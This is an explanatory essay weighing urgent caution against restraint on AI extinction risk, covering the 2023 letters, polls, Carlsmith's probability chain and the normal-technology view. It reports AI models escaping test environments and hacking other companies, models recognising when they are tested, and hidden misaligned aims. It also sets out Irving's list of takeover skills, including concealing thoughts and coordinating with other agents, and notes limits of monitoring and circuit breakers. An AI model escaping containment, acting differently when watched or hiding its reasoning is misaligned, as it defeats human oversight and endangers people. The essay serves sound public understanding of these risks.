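# How to weigh rival positions on AI risk: urgent caution and restraint

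## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

The dispute over the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, how soon that could happen, and what governments and companies should do in the meantime. Researchers argued over these questions for decades with little public notice. Since 2023, the heads of the largest AI companies, legislators and much of the public have joined them.

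Most of the dispute is between two positions. Urgent caution is the view that advanced AI may soon cause catastrophe, so governments and companies need to take strong measures now to slow or control it. Restraint is the view that the evidence is too weak for confident forecasts of catastrophe, so people should hold back from strong claims and drastic measures. Restraint here applies to what people claim and what they impose on others, not to the development of AI. Someone who holds this view may be content for development to continue at full speed, or may want governments to regulate it in ordinary ways.

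An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A global catastrophe, in the main surveys of experts, is an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but the survivors could still rebuild, so an estimate for one kind of catastrophe is not an estimate for the other. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next, and it is the main reason some people expect superintelligence soon. The Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, defines alignment as the practice of ensuring that models act in line with human values and intentions. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its makers and users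 did not intend. Advocates of urgent caution fear a misaligned superintelligence most.

### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

The public dispute took its present form in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which nearly 32,000 people have signed. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

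In May, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The May signatories asked for no particular measure, unlike the March signatories, who had asked for one without putting a figure on the danger. The lack of a specific demand helps to explain how the three chief executives could sign the statement and continue building AI.

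In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month, presents the opposing picture, in which AI changes society over decades, much as electricity did. Members of the two teams then wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They reported that they disagreed "wildly" about the long run but that their predictions for the next few years overlapped a good deal. Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 134,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly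 supports it.

In 2026 AI risk drew attention beyond specialist circles. According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that summer that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into real computer systems without permission, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure within about a week. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left, giving up his equity in the company, because the models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing.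 He added that the models now routinely recognised when they were being tested.

Colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development. Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Fortune (2026) described Coxon's warning as the first about AI to have truly gone mainstream.

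Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, examines why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days. The argument had hardly changed. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to the audience, which had turned against the building of data centres earlier in the year. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, the view count is not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

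Opinion polls show that the fear was common before September, but few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered US voters taken around the start of June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% placed AI among their top two issues. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two figures do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, because being concerned that something could happen is much weaker than thinking it likely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the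 share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A general growth in the evidence would not by itself explain this political difference.

### Forecasts, values and policies

An argument about AI risk usually contains several kinds of claims, which need different support. "AI will probably automate most AI research by 2030" is a factual forecast, and events will eventually confirm or refute it. "Extinction would be far worse than any delay in curing diseases" is a value judgement, which no observation will settle. "The United States should forbid the training of larger models" is a policy choice. To defend it, a person needs a forecast of the danger, a judgement of what is at stake, and a second forecast that people often leave out, of what the ban would actually do. It might give safety researchers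 more time, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide their view that AI is normal technology into a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can accept the description but doubt the prediction, or accept both and still want stricter rules than they do.

People's views on AI policy do not always match their estimates of the danger. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and by September 2026 he wanted development to be slower than it could be. But he has also been clear that pacing does not mean stopping, as Huamani reports, and he expects progress to remain rapid. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he gave an estimate above 10%. Polls show the same pattern among the public. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned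 about human survival, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow development down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans favoured slowing AI development and opposed stopping it.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims that companies make for language models, rejected extinction by 2030 in a reply to Coxon, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He complained that nobody had explained in convincing detail how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies believe, but doubted that their technical skill made them experts on how the rest of the world works. Yet Marcus had signed the pause letter in 2023, as the news site The Decoder reported at the time.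 In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise agreed with the "AI 2027" team that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine AI systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. It is therefore hard to predict which laws someone would support just from knowing that they think extinction is unlikely.

Two other views are often mistaken for restraint. One is that markets will keep AI safe. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that market forces are already at work and that "we don't need any new laws". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that the prospect of liability already gives each company enough reason to train its models safely. Both are confidently predicting that commercial incentives will hold up against a new kind of hazard. Someone who thinks there is too little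 evidence to predict catastrophe has no special reason to accept this prediction of safety.

The other view is that the harms AI does today matter more than extinction. A few days after the pause letter appeared, four researchers whose work it cited published a rebuttal, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They called the talk of "powerful digital minds" hype and pointed to exploited workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Like supporters of restraint, they have a low opinion of the forecasts of catastrophe, but they wanted strong regulation at once, with rules to enforce transparency and hold companies accountable for what their products put out. Their main point is about priorities, so someone could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still hold that the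 law should first help the people AI is hurting now. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who mapped the camps in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), sided mostly with this group. They also described a further camp, motivated by national security and commercial advantage, whose members talk about danger chiefly in terms of China, terrorists and criminals. They thought society was quite able to work on more than one problem at a time, and if they are right, much of the quarrel over present and future harms is about attention and money.

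### Probability and odds

A probability is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely something is. A probability of human extinction is a measure of how strongly a person expects it, given what they know, because extinction can happen only once and there are no past cases to count. Such a number is not arbitrary. If someone gives a 20% probability to each of a hundred separate claims, about twenty of them should turn out true, and if sixty do, the probabilities were too low.

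Odds express a probability by comparing the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. If the probability is 20%, the chance that it does not happen is 80%, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In general, for a probability *p* written as a fraction, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds back to a probability, so odds of 1 to 4 give 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The usual mistake is to read "1 to 4" as "one in four", which would be 25%. Odds are useful because updating them on new evidence takes a single multiplication.

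A probability means little unless the event and time frame are specified. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within a decade. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg gives it, is for a catastrophe driven by AI, with no date, so it may cover outcomes that Hubinger's leaves out. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone, which is consistent with a chance of 1% or 60%. The 27% in Jain's survey is a share of voters, and we can't infer from it what probability any of them had in mind.

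Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, with half of the probability on either side of it, and say that they have not tried to quantify the rest. Their forecast conflicts less with Hubinger's than it seems to, because if his figure is only a little above 10%, human survival is his median outcome as well.

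## The argument for urgent caution

The argument for urgent caution is a chain of seven claims:

1. AI will soon do most AI research.
2. AI that builds better AI will speed up progress.
3. The result will far exceed human ability.
4. Its aims may not be the ones its makers intended.
5. It could then disempower or kill everyone.
6. Society may not react in time.
7. Nobody could undo the mistake.

Most of the urgency comes from the two claims about research. Someone who rejects them could accept the rest of the argument and expect the danger in 2060 instead of 2029. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a careful version of this slower argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put little weight on recursive self-improvement and asked only what could happen by 2070.

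### From AI research to superintelligence

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing results. A computer can check a good deal of this work automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests or a new training method lowers a model's error rate. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is far easier when a computer can score each attempt. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest at the kind of work that produces better AI.

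Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now of the non-profit Resolution, said in June that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks it could come sooner. He sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

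The rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing a question worth asking or planning a two-year project, can't be scored automatically. Irving calls the gap between checkable tasks and these "fuzzy" ones the largest uncertainty in his forecast. He expects it to narrow, because companies already train models on critiques written by other models, and because planning skills learned in coding and theorem-proving should partly carry over. But he allows that progress could take 10 to 20 years instead, and says he hopes it will.

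If AI takes over the research, recursive self-improvement can begin. Better models write better code and turn messy information into useful training material. How much this speeds up progress depends on what AI still cannot do. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a 100-day project a hundred times faster than people, while people do the other 10% at the old speed. The project then takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of AI work, so it goes about nine times faster. It cannot go more than ten times faster until AI takes on the last tenth as well. Experiments also need chips, and having more research ideas does not speed up chip production.

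Money may explain the progress so far, which is another reason to doubt the feedback. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that the apparently exponential growth disappears after controlling for the amount invested. If so, progress could stall when investors lose confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. If these objections are right, the feedback is weaker but still present. A ninefold speed-up, if it lasted, would fit ten years of progress into about thirteen months.

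Human ability is unlikely to be a natural stopping point. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run about ten million times faster. These limits support the view that machines can surpass people, but not that they will do so quickly. As evidence of speed, *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

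Go is a favourable example, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times in a few days. Nobody can practise running a country that way. Even in chess, which has the same advantages, programs took decades to get from beginner to world champion. The argument that people will have little time to respond depends on AI passing through the human range in a few months. That is harder to believe than the claim that AI will eventually exceed human ability across the board.

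### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they like, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it behaves that way more often. They do not write the model's aims into it line by line. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only in a situation that training never covered.

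Irving gave 80,000 Hours a small example from around 2022. He and his colleagues at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions inoffensively, but it would also write horrible racist verse. Irving expects conditions to change much more when models become better than the people supervising them, and all of the companies' evidence comes from before that point. Dario Amodei took the opposite view when he and Irving discussed this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. He thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to generalise.

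One answer to the common first objection that software doesn't want anything is that the argument for urgent caution doesn't require desires in the human sense. Carlsmith requires only that a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective, using a model of the world. A chess program, for example, captures its opponent's queen without feeling anything about it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised the objection in January 2025, when he argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now classes his arguments of that time among those that have well-known answers.

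The good behaviour of existing models is a more serious objection. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), and says that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human would be a close call. The researcher Quintin Pope went further and told the podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Steven Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). If models have continued to behave well after each increase in ability so far, they may do so after the next one too.

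Hubinger is still very worried about future models, which is consistent with his view that models have a good record so far. That record comes from models whose work people can mostly check, so it is decent evidence about the next model but weaker evidence about one whose work nobody can check. He also wrote before the escapes of summer 2026. Christiano thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they improve one another, but this requires those systems to be trustworthy enough to do the work.

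### How such a system could take control

A misaligned system could threaten people without hating them. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any objective, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Irving adds that gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of good planning. Companies that train models to plan better therefore also strengthen the habits that would make a misaligned model dangerous.

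In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) argues that an AI system could kill everyone with just four types of skill. As summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), it would need to hack computers so that it could take them over and move between them, persuade people to act for it, conceal its thoughts, and plan and coordinate with other AI agents. Irving thinks companies deliberately train for very similar abilities. The list is a partial answer to Gary Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a machine would kill everyone, because it shows how a system could gain influence. It leaves out how that influence would lead to the death of every human being, which is harder to achieve than control of a government.

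Advocates of urgent caution also appeal to history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how a smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, in ways that the earlier inhabitants cannot reverse. A related comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI.

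There would probably also be more than one powerful AI, and they could check one another. Irving illustrates this with Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader could decide when to call a vote. Johnson won by waiting to call it until enough opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled opponent could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. Irving hopes developers can build training around this kind of counterbalance, but it would fail if the AI systems cooperated against people, and he lists coordination between agents as a dangerous skill.

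Catastrophe could also happen without misaligned AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people have dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to seize power. Someone convinced that alignment is easy would still have to consider these dangers, though restricting who can use AI might reduce them more than halting training would.

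### Why correction might come too late

Competition is one reason to expect a late response. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you do better by rushing too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, and you would rather win anyway. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Because each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, both can end up rushing even though both would prefer to go slowly.

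Governments also depend on the companies to tell them what has happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed the incident at the end of July, and the public did not learn until August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. A delay of two or three months would matter a great deal if AI were improving nine times faster than it does now.

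On the other hand, alarming events do produce reactions. Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, three heads of AI companies called for slower development. Carlsmith's example also shows that racing is not inevitable, since a country that trusts its rival to hold back has good reason to hold back too. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development substantially. Whether society reacts in time depends mostly on whether smaller failures come before a large one, and by how long.

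The last claim in the chain is that the mistake would be permanent. When an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but Irving points out that a serious enough failure of alignment may leave nobody able to try again. People can recover from most failures, as they did from the escapes of summer 2026, which developers can learn from. The claim applies only to a system strong enough to prevent its own correction, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that a system could take control.

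Critics reply that stopping could be permanent too. Wolajacy argues that a pause would break investment momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026) finds this hard to believe, and in *Live disagreements with people around me* compares it to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A pause might well last longer than its supporters plan, but people could still end it, while they could not undo extinction.

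### Irving's estimate of about 50%

In the TIME essay, Irving estimates about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI are still open, including what AI will be able to do and what motivations it will have.

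Irving's figure of 50% includes a judgement about how the open questions combine, as well as uncertainty about each one. Suppose three independent questions each have an even chance of going badly. The probability of catastrophe is 12.5% if all three must go badly and 87.5% if any one is enough. A reader who shares his uncertainty about each question could therefore arrive at a very different number.

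Irving's reasons for acting do not depend much on the figure. The behaviour of systems more capable than their supervisors would settle the debates, but by the time those systems exist it may be too late to change course. People who wait for agreement have therefore chosen to go ahead. This reasoning would also work at 10%, as long as the decisive evidence comes too late. Some of it may come earlier. Irving's own organisation is using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to try to show, before anyone builds a superintelligence, that some alignment methods work and others fail.

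He concludes that the time to pause is now. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) favours a version in which one company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other companies do not pause too.

### The near-certain version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their argument shares most of its claims with Irving's, but they hold several with far more confidence. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, call it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue goals, and "very likely" that these would be the wrong ones. They write that with anything like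 present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

They are much less sure about timing. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent extinction. Their near-certainty, like the book's title, is conditional on someone building superintelligence. As an illustration, suppose someone gives 95% to extinction if a company builds superintelligence with present methods, and 50% to a company doing so. The chance of extinction by that route is then 0.95 × 0.50, or about 48%, close to Irving's figure.

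They differ from Irving mainly in how hard they think alignment is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the start of a conference debate between Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work, but is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

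A claim that AI doom is nearly certain needs more support than a claim that the risk is serious, and critics have concentrated on the stronger claim. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) states one objection in its title. The AI company Mechanize objects that the case is unfalsifiable, in an essay copied on the forum GreaterWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. This objection has some force, because if a theory predicts that an AI will behave well until the moment it takes over, no amount of good behaviour before then can count against the theory. It has less force against someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% or 50%, because they can lower their estimate as good results come in.

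The case against building superintelligence does not require near-certainty of disaster, and even people who share the concern often aren't that certain. When Scott Alexander, a blogger who was then advising on grants, asked MIRI what it had that other safety groups lacked, MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in AI safety are uncertain and confused. Another reviewer, whose *Book Review* appeared on GreaterWrong, would add "probably" to the book's title but still thinks it highly unwise to build superintelligence under current conditions.

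### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report is the clearest example of putting numbers on such a chain. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
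| People can build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
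| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total is about 5%. It covers only catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and he called it "highly-unstable". Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 60% and of the fifth from 40% to 55% would double the total to nearly 11%, and nobody in 2021 had evidence precise enough to rule out changes of that size.

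Carlsmith published the 5% estimate in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022, so 5% is no longer his view. He later joined Anthropic. In his essay on restraint, where he speaks only for himself, he concludes that people should try hard to become able to slow AI development when safety requires it. He also warns that international limits could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states, and that these costs might sometimes outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

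### Two errors in multiplying the steps

Adding links to an argument can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Six links at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. Dividing a claim into parts should not change its probability, so if a claim at 80% is split in two, each half should get about 89%. But people are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%. Someone who gives each half 80% lowers the total from 80% to 64% without any new evidence about AI. The author also largely chooses the number of links. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same material as Carlsmith but uses a different set of claims, and it treats a system's awareness that it is an AI as a separate precondition.

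The same trick works in the other direction. Suppose survival requires six things: researchers find a way to align superintelligence, the method keeps working beyond human level, every leading company adopts it, nobody steals an unprotected model, governments enforce the rules, and they keep enforcing them. At 80% each, the chance of survival is 26%, so the chance of catastrophe is 74%. A person with the same moderate confidence in every step can get 26% or 74% for catastrophe, depending on which outcome they chose to break into steps. Both calculations also assume only one route to the outcome. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence is dangerous even when aligned, the chance of catastrophe by that route must be added to Carlsmith's figure.

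The other error is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that powerful systems end up with the wrong aims, and then an 80% chance that nobody corrects them in time. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. The chance of both failures is therefore 72% if alignment is hard (0.9 × 0.8) and 1% if it is easy (0.1 × 0.1), which averages to 36.5%. Multiplying the average chance of each failure (50% and 45%) gives only 22.5%, because it ignores the fact that both failures are more likely when alignment is hard.

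The truth of one premise can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith's fourth premise includes more than a trillion dollars of damage, which would alarm every government and should make the complete loss of control in the fifth premise less likely. Someone who estimated the fifth premise without taking that warning into account would overestimate the combined probability. Carlsmith guards against this by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but this works only if whoever estimates the probabilities imagines that the earlier steps have happened.

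## The argument for restraint

Critics of the argument for urgent caution need to show only that one of its seven claims is improbable, because that makes the conclusion improbable too, at least by that route. In Carlsmith's table, for example, lowering only the chance that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment, from 40% to 10%, reduces the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Supporters of restraint dispute different claims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that however capable AI becomes, it will change society slowly and people can keep control of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence, while the philosopher Dan Williams objects mainly to the timetable. Gary Marcus rejects the forecasts of extinction too, and he thinks talking about them draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

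### From invention to everyday use

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with new laws and new ways of running a firm. Invention can progress very fast while little changes outside the laboratory.

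Suppose a new method takes 2 years to invent, 3 years to turn into a good product and 15 years to spread. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the whole process takes 18.2 years instead of 20.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

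Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the systems in use relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the hospital software company Epic, shows why institutions hesitate. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use in a tool meant to warn doctors before they start treatment.

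Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. A car also improves with practice, but its developers can't let it crash a million times.

This is good evidence about hospitals and roads, but weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model on their own code the day they finish training it, without waiting for regulators or customers. The feedback that advocates of urgent caution fear would happen inside those companies, before most of society had adopted the new models.

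Narayanan and Kapoor answer that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so even unlimited progress in methods would not by itself produce a catastrophe. The escapes of summer 2026 count against this, since OpenAI's models got out during testing, not deployment. The damage was limited, as a supporter of restraint can fairly point out. But the incidents show that a system can cause trouble outside a company before the company decides to release it.

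Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will make everyone reckless. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. For competition between countries, they compare AI with nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but they never raced to build unsafe power stations, because an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. They allow for exceptions such as social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to act, partly because social harms are so hard to trace back to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. And the comparison with power stations works only if accidents stay local, but a system able to copy itself across the internet would not stay local.

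### Capability and power

The second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about what AI could do to people if it did become extremely capable. They define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that power matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

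Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control of AI only if it became more capable and that capability then gave it power. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable indefinitely, and they want to prevent it from gaining power. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs for its task, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

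They also expect organisations to test AI on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Their example is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores the traffic laws, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A system that takes its instructions too literally would therefore never be given enough power to endanger humanity.

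That is a convincing answer to the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally, but it is less convincing against one that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. However, if Jacob Coxon is right that models now routinely recognise tests, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

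Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how much people can contribute alongside AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They think machines can far outperform humans at chess because speed matters so much in the game. In most other work, they expect people to be close to the best possible performance, because chance accounts for the rest. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

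In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens replies that this comparison can never go against humans, because any improvement in AI also improves the team of human and AI. The blogger cites chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted matches between human-computer teams and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the human partner added nothing. Speed doesn't explain every such case. People had got stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, so they had been far below the accuracy that was possible.

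The chess example also matters for safety, because a person who no longer adds anything to the team seems unlikely to notice a bad decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes tends to turn approval into a rubber stamp. The methods they prefer, such as limited access and automatic shut-off, need less human judgement at each step. But somebody still has to decide what access is safe, and a very capable system may find uses for its access that nobody thought of.

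Oliviahelens also doubts that intelligence and power can be separated so easily. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and governments that wanted nuclear weapons hired physicists. Intelligence is therefore necessary for power, but not sufficient. An AI system would also need goals and the means to act, and companies are supplying both because customers will pay for an agent that can book a trip or run a project.

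### Slow change and normal change

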